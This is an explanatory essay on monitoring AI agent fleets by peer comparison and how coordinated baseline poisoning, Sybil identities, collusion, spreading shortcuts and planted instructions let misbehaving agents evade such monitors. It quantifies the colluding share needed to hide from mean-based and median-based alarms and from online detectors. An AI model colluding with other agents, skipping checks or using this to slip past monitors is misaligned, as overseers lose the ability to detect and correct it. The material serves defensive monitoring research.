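# Protecting population-based anomaly detection of AI agents from coordinated baseline poisoning

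## How monitoring by comparison with peers works, and how a shared shift defeats it

Population-based anomaly detection compares each actor in a group of similar actors with the rest and flags any that behaves very differently. It needs no outside standard of right behaviour, because "normal" means whatever most of the group does. Banks have tried it on card accounts, and companies run it on their employees' computer accounts. Software firms now offer related tools for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task by calling tools, sending messages and changing files with little human direction.

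The monitor compares each agent with a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal behaviour. When the baseline comes from a peer group, the monitored agents supply the standard for one another. If enough of them change together, the baseline shifts too, and none of them stands out. In coordinated baseline poisoning, many agents or accounts deliberately cause this shift so that bad behaviour looks normal.

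### The monitoring loop

The monitor starts from a log of every action an agent takes. Raw entries are too varied to compare, so the monitor turns them into measures, usually counts or rates over a fixed period, such as tool calls per hour, money paid out per day, or outside writes per hour. An outside write is any action that changes something beyond the agent's own workspace, such as an email to a customer or a post on a public website. The choice of measures depends on the agent's job, and the monitor can't detect unusual behavior that the measures don't capture. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests measuring outbound emails and cross-customer retrievals for a support agent, and commit rates and executed commands for a coding agent.

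The next step is to form a peer group. An operator can do this in advance by grouping agents with the same role. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for monitoring agents, defines the term in roughly this way. Alternatively, the monitor can infer the group from past behaviour by finding the agents with the most similar records.

From the group it estimates the baseline. For a single measure the simplest baseline is a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, which describes how far members typically lie from the mean. An agent with value x then gets the score

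z = (x − m) / s,

its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen.

An alarm is only a reason to investigate, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Bolton and Hand (2002) give an example in *Statistical Fraud Detection*. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of honest records and 99% of fraudulent ones, and one record in 1,000 is fraudulent. Of every 100 records it flags, only about 9 are fraudulent. Operators therefore always have a reason to keep alarm thresholds high. Operators of AI agents are also under pressure to act before anyone has investigated, since an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. AWS recommends that once severity passes a set level, the system automatically save the agent's memory and pending operations, then revoke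 its credentials, then notify the workflows that depend on it.

Finally, the monitor updates the baseline and the loop begins again. The update is necessary because honest behaviour changes, but it also lets earlier odd behaviour become part of the norm. Bolton and Hand, writing about computer intrusion, warn that a detector must adapt to change, but not so rapidly that it accepts intrusions as legitimate.

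### Card fraud and company security

Bolton and Hand presented a version of this loop, called peer group analysis, at a credit-scoring conference in 2001. Weston, Adams, Hand and colleagues (2007) later tested it on real card accounts in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*. They took four months of data and kept the roughly 4,000 accounts that had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. In the final month, 6% of these accounts had fraud.

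Every midnight the method summarised an account's past seven days in three numbers: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions, and the entropy of merchant categories (how widely the spending spread across kinds of shop). Its peer group was the 100 active accounts whose earlier histories lay closest to its own. The method then computed the Mahalanobis distance of the account from the group,

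D = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where y is the account's three numbers, μ the group's mean and C its covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. For a single measure D is just the size of z. The team also ran the test with every other account as the peer group, to find out whether the method did anything more than pick out accounts that were unusual for the whole population. They concluded that it did: it found frauds that were odd for their peers while being unremarkable among card accounts at large.

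The slides also consider fraud inside the peer group. Fraudulent members can cause masking, where outliers escape detection because they have widened or moved the baseline, and swamping, where the distorted baseline makes honest members look like outliers. Weston and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that an account that has strayed far from its own peers on a given day should not count as anyone else's peer that day. For each peer group, they kept the 75% of members that lay closest to their own peer groups. This works against thieves who act separately, since each stands out among honest neighbours. It works much less well against a coordinated group, because members who move together and serve as one another's peers stay close to their own peer groups and pass the filter.

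Company security developed in a similar way. NIDES, an intrusion detector that SRI built in the 1990s, learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole. This approach is now called user and entity behaviour analytics. Microsoft's Sentinel product builds each baseline from an account's own history, its peers and the whole organisation. To judge whether an action is uncommon, Sentinel uses the last 10 days of the user's own activity and the last 180 days of their peers' activity, and it recalculates the baseline each time it is needed.

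### The appeal for AI agents, and the doubts

Comparison with peers is attractive because nobody has to specify bad behaviour in advance. The main alternative, supervised detection, learns from labelled examples of fraud and honest dealing, and Bolton and Hand point out that it can only catch types of fraud that have already occurred. For AI agents, there are few labelled examples and many possible kinds of misconduct. Deployments also differ, and according to Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection*, no generic template can fully capture the baseline that an organisation's own agents create. A fleet of agents running one model on similar instructions is probably more uniform than any group of cardholders, which should make a lone deviant easier to spot.

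Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners for *Signals in the Noise* about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Three of the 14 interviews were on behavioural signs. The experts in those three agreed that anomaly detection was the most practical method, and one, an AI safety researcher, argued that it was the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before.

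An AI security engineer, interviewed for another part of the study, was much less hopeful. The engineer described years of attempts to flag odd server and browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written signatures of known threats had worked better, according to the engineer. Microsoft's experience offers some support for this view. In March 2026 it discontinued two of Sentinel's anomaly detections, both for suspicious internet domain names, because their results were of low quality.

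The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound, since nobody can write a signature for a threat that has never appeared. But the sample is tiny, and at the time of the interviews the experts knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI against which to check their judgement. The safety researcher also conceded that a sufficiently advanced system could blend into normal behaviour. Besides adapting to the norm in this way, a group of agents can shift the norm towards its own existing behaviour.

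### A running example

Suppose honest agents in a large fleet average 10 outside writes an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. The operator sets the alarm at 3 standard deviations above the mean, so any agent that makes more than 16 writes in an hour triggers it. The threshold could hardly go much lower, because it already produces false alarms. If the honest counts follow a bell curve, about 1.35 in every 1,000 honest agents will pass 16 by chance in any given hour, which is about 32 false alarms a day per 1,000 agents.

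An attacker now takes over one agent and uses it to send out customer records. The agent's rate rises to 20 writes an hour, which gives it a score of (20 − 10) / 2 = 5, and the monitor flags the agent. In a large fleet, one agent barely changes the baseline mean or standard deviation.

If many agents move to 20, each of them pulls the mean upward, which shrinks the top of the fraction. The gap between the agents at 10 and those at 20 also increases the standard deviation, which enlarges the bottom. The score of every agent at 20 therefore falls, although each is doing exactly what the first one did. The contaminated share is the fraction of the peer group whose behaviour is controlled, colluding or corrupted. At some contaminated share, the score drops below 3 and the alarm does not go off. If nearly the whole fleet moves, an honest agent still at 10 becomes the outlier.

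The required share depends on how the monitor estimates its baseline. Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance by its breakdown point, the smallest share of contaminated data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

### Four ways a norm can move

The score is the same whatever caused the agents' behavior to shift. The cause still matters a great deal to an investigator, because different causes leave different traces and require different fixes.

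One party may be running many accounts or agents that pass as independent. These are called Sybil identities. Someone who registers 300 agents on a platform of 1,000 controls 30% of the peer group without persuading or corrupting anybody. The useful evidence here is who registered the agents, who pays for them, and who holds their keys.

Agents that really are separate may collude, meaning they coordinate in ways that the system's rules or operators do not intend. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues described a case where the same model runs both inside and outside a company, and the outside copy works with the inside one to extract information. He thought such coordination might show up as agents in different departments reading and transferring data in a synchronised pattern. This is a form of lockstep behaviour, in which accounts or agents act alike, on the same targets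 at the same times, more than chance would explain.

A habit can also spread without the agents agreeing to it. Suppose one agent finds that it finishes sooner if it skips a check. A second agent reads the first one's work and copies the shortcut, and a third copies the second. The change spreads through contact between agents, so the order in which they changed is the evidence to examine.

Agents can also change together without a plan because they share a model, an update or an input. This is called a common-cause shift. Bollinger and colleagues describe how it could happen with AI products that one vendor embeds in hundreds of client organisations. A fault in the underlying agent reaches all the clients, no single client can see the pattern across the others, and the vendor has no obligation to disclose it. AWS sensibly recommends comparing anomalies with the record of model and configuration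 changes, but this requires detecting an anomaly first. When an update shifts every member of the peer group at once, a monitor that compares agents only with their peers detects no anomaly.

The categories overlap when an attacker plants instructions in a document that every agent reads. The attacker then produces a common-cause shift on purpose, without needing fake identities or willing accomplices.

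### Sudden shifts, gradual shifts and the choice of yardstick

A monitor can compare an agent's behaviour with that of its peers or with the agent's own past behaviour. AWS, for instance, recommends a baseline for each agent that adapts as the agent's behaviour varies. A monitor can also use a fixed reference, a standard of normal behaviour that the monitored agents cannot change, such as a frozen record or a written rule. These three methods fail in different circumstances.

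Suppose many agents jump from 10 to 20 writes overnight. Comparing them with their peers may show nothing, but if each agent's own record has the same mean and spread as the fleet's, each is now 5 standard deviations above its own past mean. The monitor has to react at once, though. After one day at the new level, an agent's 10-day record has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of about 3.6, so an agent still at 20 scores only 2.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

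Comparing an agent with a moving record of its own behaviour misses a slow drift altogether. If an agent adds a tenth of a write to its hourly rate each day, it reaches 20 after 100 days, yet on any given day it is only 0.55 writes above its average for the previous ten, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If it drifts alone, comparison with its peers exposes it once it passes 16, around day 60, but this fails if the fleet drifts with it. The table shows the cases for the running example, assuming that "many" means enough agents to hide among peers.

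| Shift from 10 to 20 writes an hour | Own last 10 days | Current peers | Record frozen at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, overnight | Caught, on the first day only | Caught | Caught |
| One agent, over 100 days | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Many agents, overnight | Caught, on the first day only | Missed | Caught |
| Many agents, over 100 days | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Bolton and Hand mention a suggested safeguard of leaving very suspicious scores out of the update. This makes the baseline absorb a sudden jump by a few agents more slowly, but it has no effect on a drift whose daily steps never look suspicious.

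The right-hand column favours the fixed reference, but that advantage depends on honest behaviour staying the same. If the company doubles its customers and every honest agent starts sending twice as many emails, the fixed reference triggers an alarm for each of them until someone replaces it. Comparison with peers avoids these false alarms because it ignores changes shared by the whole group. For the same reason, it misses a coordinated attack, and distinguishing the two cases requires information beyond the peers' numbers. Some commercial tools already combine different types of reference. Microsoft (2026), for example, describes scoring agents on both policy-defined indicators and behavioural baselines.

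### The same problem in reputation systems

A reputation system is a program that collects members' ratings of one another, or records of their past dealings, and turns them into scores that help others decide whom to trust. Online marketplaces rate sellers this way. Reputation systems have the same weakness as peer monitoring, because both rely on reports or behaviour from the parties they judge. A seller with fifty fake buyer accounts can write fifty good reviews, much as an attacker with fifty agents can add fifty examples to the monitor's baseline of normal conduct. Researchers have worked on fake accounts and colluding raters for decades. One defence starts with a trusted seed, a small set of agents or accounts whose honesty the operator has established by other means, and extends trust from them to others.

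Some of that work should apply to fleets of AI agents, but there are two differences. A fake review takes almost no effort to write, but to shift a behavioural baseline, agents must actually perform the behaviour or someone must forge the logs, which gives the defender a little more evidence. The other difference favours the attacker. Lockstep among customers who have never met is suspicious because they seldom buy the same things from the same sellers at the same minute, but honest copies of one model working from the same instructions may act in lockstep every day.

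## Statistical theory: how many agents it takes to move the norm

The number of agents an attacker needs depends mostly on how the monitor calculates its baseline. In the running example, honest agents average 10 outside writes an hour and the attacker's agents make 20. The attacker then needs about 6% of the fleet to defeat a monitor that uses the mean and standard deviation, and about 24% to defeat one that uses the median and a matching measure of spread. If the attacker controls more than half the fleet, no method can identify the honest group from the agents' numbers alone.

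### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates this with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If someone misplaces a decimal point and writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean jumps to 17.65 and the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41. A larger error would move both further, without limit. Since one bad value among n is enough, both have a breakdown point of 1/n, which is practically 0 in a large group.

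The median, the middle value when the data are in order, is 6.28 with or without the slip. To drag it far away, an attacker has to control the middle of the ranking, which takes about half the data. Its breakdown point is therefore one half. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) takes each value's distance from the median and finds the median of those distances. A scaling factor of 1.4826 makes the result agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The MAD of the five lengths is 0.044 in both versions, and its breakdown point is also 50%. The interquartile range, another common measure of spread, has a breakdown point of only 25%.

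The slip also masks itself by corrupting the mean and standard deviation. Measured against these, the value 63.1 scores only 1.79, while measured against the median and MAD it scores 1,277.5. The highest possible score in a group of n is (n − 1)/√n, so no value in a group of five can score above 1.79. With ten or fewer agents the limit is below 3, so an alarm set at 3 standard deviations can never go off unless the monitor leaves each agent out of its own baseline. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Leys and colleagues, who in 2013 found that the mean and standard deviation rule was still common practice and recommended the MAD instead.

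### Why one half is the limit

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove that no translation-equivariant estimate of a group's centre can have a breakdown point above one half. An estimate is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount to every value adds that amount to the estimate. A baseline needs roughly this property to follow honest changes in workload.

The proof compares two ways of corrupting the same honest data. In the first, the attacker raises half of the values by λ. In the second, the attacker lowers the other half by λ instead. The second data set is the first with λ subtracted from every value, so its estimate must be λ lower. If corrupting half the data could move the estimate by at most some fixed distance B, the two estimates would lie at most 2B apart. But the attacker can choose λ larger than 2B, so no such B exists.

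The difficulty is even clearer when coordinated attackers are the majority. If 60% of a fleet are attackers at 20 and 40% are honest agents at 10, the monitor receives the same numbers as it would if the 60% were honest and the 40% were attackers. A method that treats all agents alike must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Outside knowledge removes the limit. Davies and Gather point out that someone who knows the range in which the true centre lies can build an estimate with a breakdown point of 1. An operator who is sure that the honest average lies between 5 and 15 writes an hour can restrict the estimate to that range. No number of attackers can then push it past 15, though they can still move it within the range. This is a simple form of fixed reference, and its reliability depends on how well the operator knows the work.

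Even the MAD's breakdown point of one half assumes that few agents have exactly the same value. Davies and Gather give the breakdown point as 1/2 − Δ, where Δ is the largest share of the data at any single value. Suppose 30% of a fleet makes no outside writes in a given hour. An attacker who brings another 20% to zero makes the MAD zero. Even a tiny departure from the median then looks infinitely large, and the monitor floods its operator with false alarms. Copies of one model working from the same instructions probably produce many such ties. Davies and Gather propose a modified MAD that reaches the best possible breakdown point, (1 − Δ)/2, or 35% in this case.

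Circular measures, such as the time of day at which an agent acts, need separate treatment because 23:59 and 00:01 are close together. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) proves that the circular version of the MAD has a breakdown point below one half, but that another estimator reaches one half.

### Masking starts well below the breakdown point

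An attacker rarely needs to push the baseline to infinity. In the running example, the alarm goes off above 16 writes an hour, and the attacker only has to raise that threshold to 20.

Suppose a share e of the agents moves to exactly 20, while the honest ones keep their mean of 10 and standard deviation of 2. The mean of the whole fleet becomes 10 + 10e. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, becomes

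4(1 − e) + 100e(1 − e).

The first term is the honest agents' own variation, and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. The threshold of mean plus 3 standard deviations reaches 20 when

10(1 − e) = 3√((1 − e)(4 + 100e)),

which gives e = 0.064. In a fleet of 1,000, 64 agents can hide one another.

A larger jump is hardly easier to catch, because it also widens the spread. The score of the group's members stays below √((1 − e)/e) however far they jump. If the group makes up 10% of the fleet, that limit is 3, so this monitor misses a jump of any size.

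With the median and MAD, the attacker's agents affect the threshold only by taking up places at the top of the ranking. The median becomes 10 + 2Φ⁻¹(0.5/(1 − e)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, and the MAD grows similarly. At an attacker share of e = 24.1%, the median is 10.8 and the MAD is 3.06, so the threshold of median plus 3 MADs reaches 20. The table gives the highest hourly rate at which a group moving together escapes each alarm in a large fleet.

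| Share moving together | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 MADs |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 5% | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| 10% | No limit | 17.1 |
| 20% | No limit | 18.9 |
| 30% | No limit | 22.2 |
| 40% | No limit | 29.2 |

The median and MAD are clearly better, but their breakdown point of one half is of little use for judging the attacks an operator would worry about. An attacker who controls 30% of the fleet can more than double its agents' output without triggering an alarm.

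The attacker raises the threshold mainly by increasing the spread. If the monitor recalculates the mean every hour but keeps the standard deviation fixed at its old value of 2, the threshold is 16 + 10e, and the attacker needs 40% of the fleet instead of 6.4%. With a median and a fixed spread, the attacker needs 49%. In this example, keeping the spread fixed protects the monitor more than switching to the median does. But if honest agents' work becomes more varied, false alarms rise until somebody resets the fixed value.

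### A detector that keeps learning

These calculations use a single snapshot of the fleet. Many monitors instead update their baseline with each new observation, which lets an attacker move it in small steps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyzes how far such an attack can shift the baseline.

Their detector keeps a centre c, the average of n past data points, and flags any new point that lies further from it than a fixed radius r. It starts from clean data. Only points within the radius enter the average, so the attacker must submit points that pass as normal and still pull the centre towards a target A outside the radius. The attacker knows the algorithm and all the data, and can add points but cannot change existing ones. Kloft and Laskov measure its progress by the relative displacement,

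Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

where c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ the centre after i steps, and a the direction from c₀ to the target, as a vector of length 1. A displacement of 1 means that the centre has moved by one radius. The attacker's best move at each step is to place a point on the very edge of the accepted region, at cᵢ + ra.

If the detector never forgets anything, the update rule is

cᵢ₊₁ = (1 − 1/(n + i)) cᵢ + (1/(n + i)) xᵢ,

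where xᵢ is the new point. Each new point counts for less than the one before. Theorem 3 states that after i attack points

Dᵢ ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

so the attacker needs at least n(exp(Dᵢ) − 1) points. Moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1.7n points, and moving it by five takes 147n. The cost grows exponentially with the distance.

A detector that remembers everything can hardly adapt, however, which defeats the purpose of updating. With a window of fixed size n, it has to drop something whenever it adds a point. The simplest version removes a point's worth of the current average:

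cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (1/n)(xᵢ − cᵢ).

Theorem 4 states that under the best attack Dᵢ = i/n. Moving the norm five radii now takes 5n points instead of 147n. Dropping a random old point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations with 100 starting points and between 2 and 100 dimensions, the attack still progressed linearly, and was faster in higher dimensions.

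Both theorems assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. In practice honest data keep arriving and pull the centre back. Suppose each new point is the attacker's with probability ν. Suppose also that the honest points are independent, average c₀, lie within one radius of it, and always enter the average. For the fixed window, Theorem 8 gives the expected displacement under the best attack as

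E(Dᵢ) = (1 − aᵢ) ν/(1 − ν), where aᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ.

As i grows, aᵢ shrinks to zero, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. The further the centre has moved, the more each honest point pulls it back, until that pull balances the attacker's push. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half the data by one radius. The variance of the displacement shrinks to zero as i and n grow.

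The assumption that honest points always enter the average is generous. Once the centre has moved, some honest points fall outside the radius, the detector rejects them, and they stop pulling. Theorem 12 replaces the assumption with a safeguard: if the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, it returns to its safe original state. If honest data are also symmetric along the direction of attack, then

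The bound is E(Dᵢ) ≤ (1 − aᵢ) (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)), where aᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)(1 − α)/n)ⁱ.

When α = 0, this bound equals the earlier ceiling. At ν = 5%, raising α from 0 to 0.5% raises the ceiling only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. But limiting false alarms cannot replace limiting the attacker's share, because the ceiling grows without bound as ν approaches 1.

The ceiling implies that an attacker who needs a displacement D must supply at least D/(1 + D) of the data. In the running example, the radius is 6 and the target of 20 lies 4 beyond the edge, so D is 4/6, or 2/3, and the attacker needs 40% of the data. This matches the earlier figure for a moving mean with a fixed spread, for the same reason. Kloft and Laskov deliberately keep the radius fixed, because an attacker could also poison a learned radius.

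In a fleet, ν is a share of the data, and an attacker can increase it without acquiring more agents. If every action enters the baseline separately, 5% of the agents, acting twice as often as the rest, supply 9.5% of the data. Entering each agent once per period keeps their share at 5%.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of real web requests to a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as normal data and used 69 instances of 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, as attacks. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the radius so that the detector would flag one normal request in 1,000.

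When the attacker supplied all the new data, it succeeded against the version that is hardest to attack, which drops the nearest old point, by overwriting between 2% and 35% of the original 250 training points. The centre moved about half as fast as the simple i/n rule predicts, partly because the attacker has to build real requests and cannot always place a point in the ideal position.

The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the normal region, so the predicted share of traffic an attacker would need was modest, from 5.5% to 15.2% depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks agreed closely with these predictions. For the most distant exploit, predicted to need 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, predicted to need 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

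Theorem 3 also offers little extra protection at these short distances. To move the centre by 0.179 radii, an attacker needs 0.179n points against a fixed window and at least 0.196n against unlimited memory. The exponential protection helps only against behaviour that is far from normal. The ceiling also depends on honest traffic staying centred where it began. If a company's workload grows, honest agents move the centre, and an attacker can add to that displacement.

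### When honest agents are the minority

When more than half of the agents are colluding, the monitor cannot identify the honest norm, but it may still narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies list-decodable learning, where an algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate.

Suppose 30% of a fleet's agents are honest and average 10 writes an hour. The attacker controls the rest, with 40% of the fleet averaging 20 writes and 30% averaging 30. A defender can't tell from these rates alone which group is honest, but can list three candidate norms of 10, 20 and 30 writes an hour. In general, fake data that resemble the honest data can bias an estimate only slightly, and fake data that differ a lot form a separate cluster that an algorithm can split off. If h is the honest share, the list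 of candidates need only be about as long as some power of 1/h.

The operator can then use a little trusted data to pick the right entry. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and estimate that, with m candidates, the number of verified points needed grows only with log(m). In the example, an operator might audit four agents and find them honest. Their average would have a standard error of 1 write an hour, which is too rough for a precise baseline but easily good enough to choose between 10, 20 and 30. The operator can then estimate the norm more exactly from the whole cluster around 10. This is a mathematical reason to keep even a very small trusted seed.

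The guarantee is rather loose, however. When more than half the data are honest, the error is at most a constant times σ, where σ bounds the honest spread in any direction. When half or fewer are honest, the error grows to about σ/√h, where h is the honest fraction, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With σ = 2 and 10% honest agents, the error is already about 6 writes an hour, as wide as the alarm margin in the running example. The verified points must also come from the same distribution as the honest data. Trusted agents that do a different job would give the wrong norm, and if they share a model with the rest of the fleet, a faulty update could shift them too.

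### Small shifts in many measures at once

A real monitor tracks many measures, which gives colluding agents more room to shift the baseline. The best evidence on this comes from distributed learning, where many machines train one model together. Each machine sends the server a gradient, a long list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and the server averages them. Some machines may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything. Robust aggregation tries to find an average that such machines cannot move far, which is the same problem as estimating the baseline of honest agents from a contaminated peer group.

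*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that 20% of the machines training an image classifier could cut its accuracy by 50% with small, carefully chosen changes that passed every defence then in use.

This can happen because a shift can be small in every measure yet large overall, as in the attacks that *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes. Suppose a monitor has 100 independent measures, and colluding agents shift each one by half a standard deviation, so that no single measure looks odd. If the monitor adds up all 100 standardised measures, the honest totals have a standard deviation of 10 and the colluders' totals are 50 higher. That puts the colluders 5 standard deviations out, as far as the lone agent at 20 writes an hour. But the monitor has to find the right combination of measures, because the attacker can choose a different combination to shift.

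This is why taking the median of each measure separately doesn't solve the problem. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, call a method weak if its worst-case error grows with √d, where d is the number of measures, and strong if it does not. They express the error as a multiple of the honest data's spread in the direction where that spread is widest. The median and the trimmed mean, which discards the extremes before averaging, are both weak, so the bound on their error is about ten times larger with 100 measures than with one.

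They also class the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, as weak. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) calls the median's robustness independent of dimension. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), the usual definition hides the effect of dimension because it measures error against a total honest variation that can grow with the number of dimensions. An operator comparing such guarantees should therefore check what each one measures error against.

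Strong methods find the direction in which the group is most spread out. Colluders who shift in the same direction must widen the spread along it. In the example with 100 measures, if 20% of the agents collude, the variance along their shared direction is about five times the honest level. The algorithm removes points at random, with a higher chance for those far out along the direction of greatest spread, then repeats the search on the remaining points.

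Lee and colleagues made this fast enough for neural networks with an algorithm called RandEigen. They tested it with 100 machines, 20 of them malicious, on recognising handwritten digits. Without an attack, the model reached 94.5% accuracy. Under an attack designed to beat strong methods, RandEigen kept it at 93.4%, while two earlier implementations fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. The earlier implementations split the data into blocks of 1,000 dimensions because of memory limits, and they stopped at a preset threshold that the attacker could stay just below. RandEigen instead stops when the largest spread no longer changes.

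The filter's mathematical guarantee covers contaminated shares below 1/12, though in the experiments the filter worked at shares up to 33%. Beyond that, either accuracy fell sharply or the attacker's hidden behaviours got through as often as with no defence. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step much. In a fleet monitor, an honest minority with an unusual job would also widen the spread in one direction, and the filter would remove it as readily as an attacker.

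Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate both effects with the body and brain weights of 28 animal species. Three dinosaurs stretch the ordinary estimate of the normal range so far that they end up near its edge, while a robust estimate places them well outside. The dinosaurs are members of a different population, not errors, and Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points before removing them.

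More machines do not make the attacker's influence go away. Suppose m machines each hold n data points and a share e of them is Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

(1/√n)(e + 1/√m).

Adding machines shrinks only the second term. With e at 10%, the two terms are equal at 100 machines, and going from 100 to 10,000 cuts the total by less than half. More data from each machine helps because it makes honest reports more alike, so corrupted reports are harder to hide among them. A fleet operator can get some of the same benefit by averaging each agent's data over a longer period, but this makes the alarm slower. In the simulations in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), with 10% and 20% of machines corrupted, the median and trimmed mean kept the error stable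 but did not eliminate it.

### How many independent agents a fleet really contains

The error bound for distributed learning assumes that honest machines draw their data independently. Agents that share a model, instructions or inputs tend to vary together, so a large fleet contains less information than its size suggests. If every pair of agents has correlation r, the average of n agents is only as reliable as the average of

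n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 10,000 agents and r = 0.05, this effective number is about 20. Making the fleet bigger barely changes it, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

The correlation between agents makes it easier for an attacker to shift the fleet's average unnoticed. Suppose the operator compares the fleet's hourly average with a frozen record and treats anything within 3 standard deviations as ordinary variation. If 10,000 agents were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.02 writes an hour, and an attacker could move only 0.6% of them from 10 to 20 writes an hour before the average left that range. With r = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the attacker can move 13%, which is more than the 6.4% it needs to hide its agents from a monitor based on the peer group's mean and standard deviation.

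Correlation also makes the contaminated share less predictable. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised. If compromises happen independently, the share in a fleet of 10,000 almost always lies between 4.3% and 5.7%. If they have a correlation of 0.05, because one flaw tends to affect many agents, the standard deviation of the share is about 4.9 percentage points. A share of 10% is then only about one standard deviation above the average, and at that share the ordinary three-standard-deviation alarm misses a joint jump of any size.

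## Identity theory: why counting accounts fails when accounts are cheap

With an alarm based on the median, an attacker in the running example needs about 24% of the fleet to hide. How hard it is to get that share depends on what an account costs. If 1,000 honest agents work on a platform where anyone can register more accounts for free, an attacker can hide by registering 318. With 1,001, the attacker's accounts outnumber the honest agents and exceed the highest breakdown point any baseline can have.

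Engineers met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where members' computers exchange files or services directly and no central server decides who may join. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes these networks' vulnerability to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

### One party, many names

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that one party can nearly always pose as many unless a central authority certifies identities. The proof distinguishes an entity, a party with its own computing resources, from an identity, a name that persists across messages. Members know one another only through messages. The other assumptions favor the defender, since every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and encryption works. Encryption stops an attacker from impersonating an existing identity, but the attacker can still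 create a thousand new identities by generating new keys.

Without an authority, the only direct evidence that two identities belong to different parties is that together they do something one party could not do alone. A member might send each identity a random number y and ask for values x and z such that putting x, y and z together through a hash function (a standard way of scrambling data) gives a result ending in n zero bits. Finding an answer takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries, while checking it takes one. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to solve in the time allowed. An attacker with ρ times that member's computing power can solve ρ puzzles in that time, and so present ρ identities.

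The tests must also run at the same time. If a member tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for each identity in turn, however many there are. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a member can make every identity store a large block of unique data and ask for extracts at any later date. But this works only if the data fill most of the newcomer's disk, which leaves little room for anything useful.

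Members could share the work of testing by accepting any identity that q existing members vouch for. This fails if attackers already hold q accepted identities, since those can vouch for any number of others. It also fails if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and q = 50, an attacker can divide them into 20 groups of 50 and present a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity then has 50 honest members vouching for it, so even an attacker with the weakest machine in the network gets 20 identities. As a result, a network that can tolerate 24% bad identities can tolerate only 1.2% bad parties.

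Douceur concludes that a network without an authority needs nearly equal resources among its members, simultaneous testing across the whole system, and more vouchers per newcomer than there are bad members, none of which is realistic at scale.

The authority can be implicit. For example, some networks identified their members by internet address, and so relied on the organizations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would inadvertently undermine this protection. Certificates help only if the authority gives each party exactly one, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

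### Rules that treat every account alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved a limit on what a monitor can gain by looking at who deals with whom instead of counting accounts. They represent the accounts as points in a graph, with an arrow from i to j weighted by the amount of trust that i reports in j. A reputation function uses this graph to give every account a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the arrows and their weights, not on the accounts' names.

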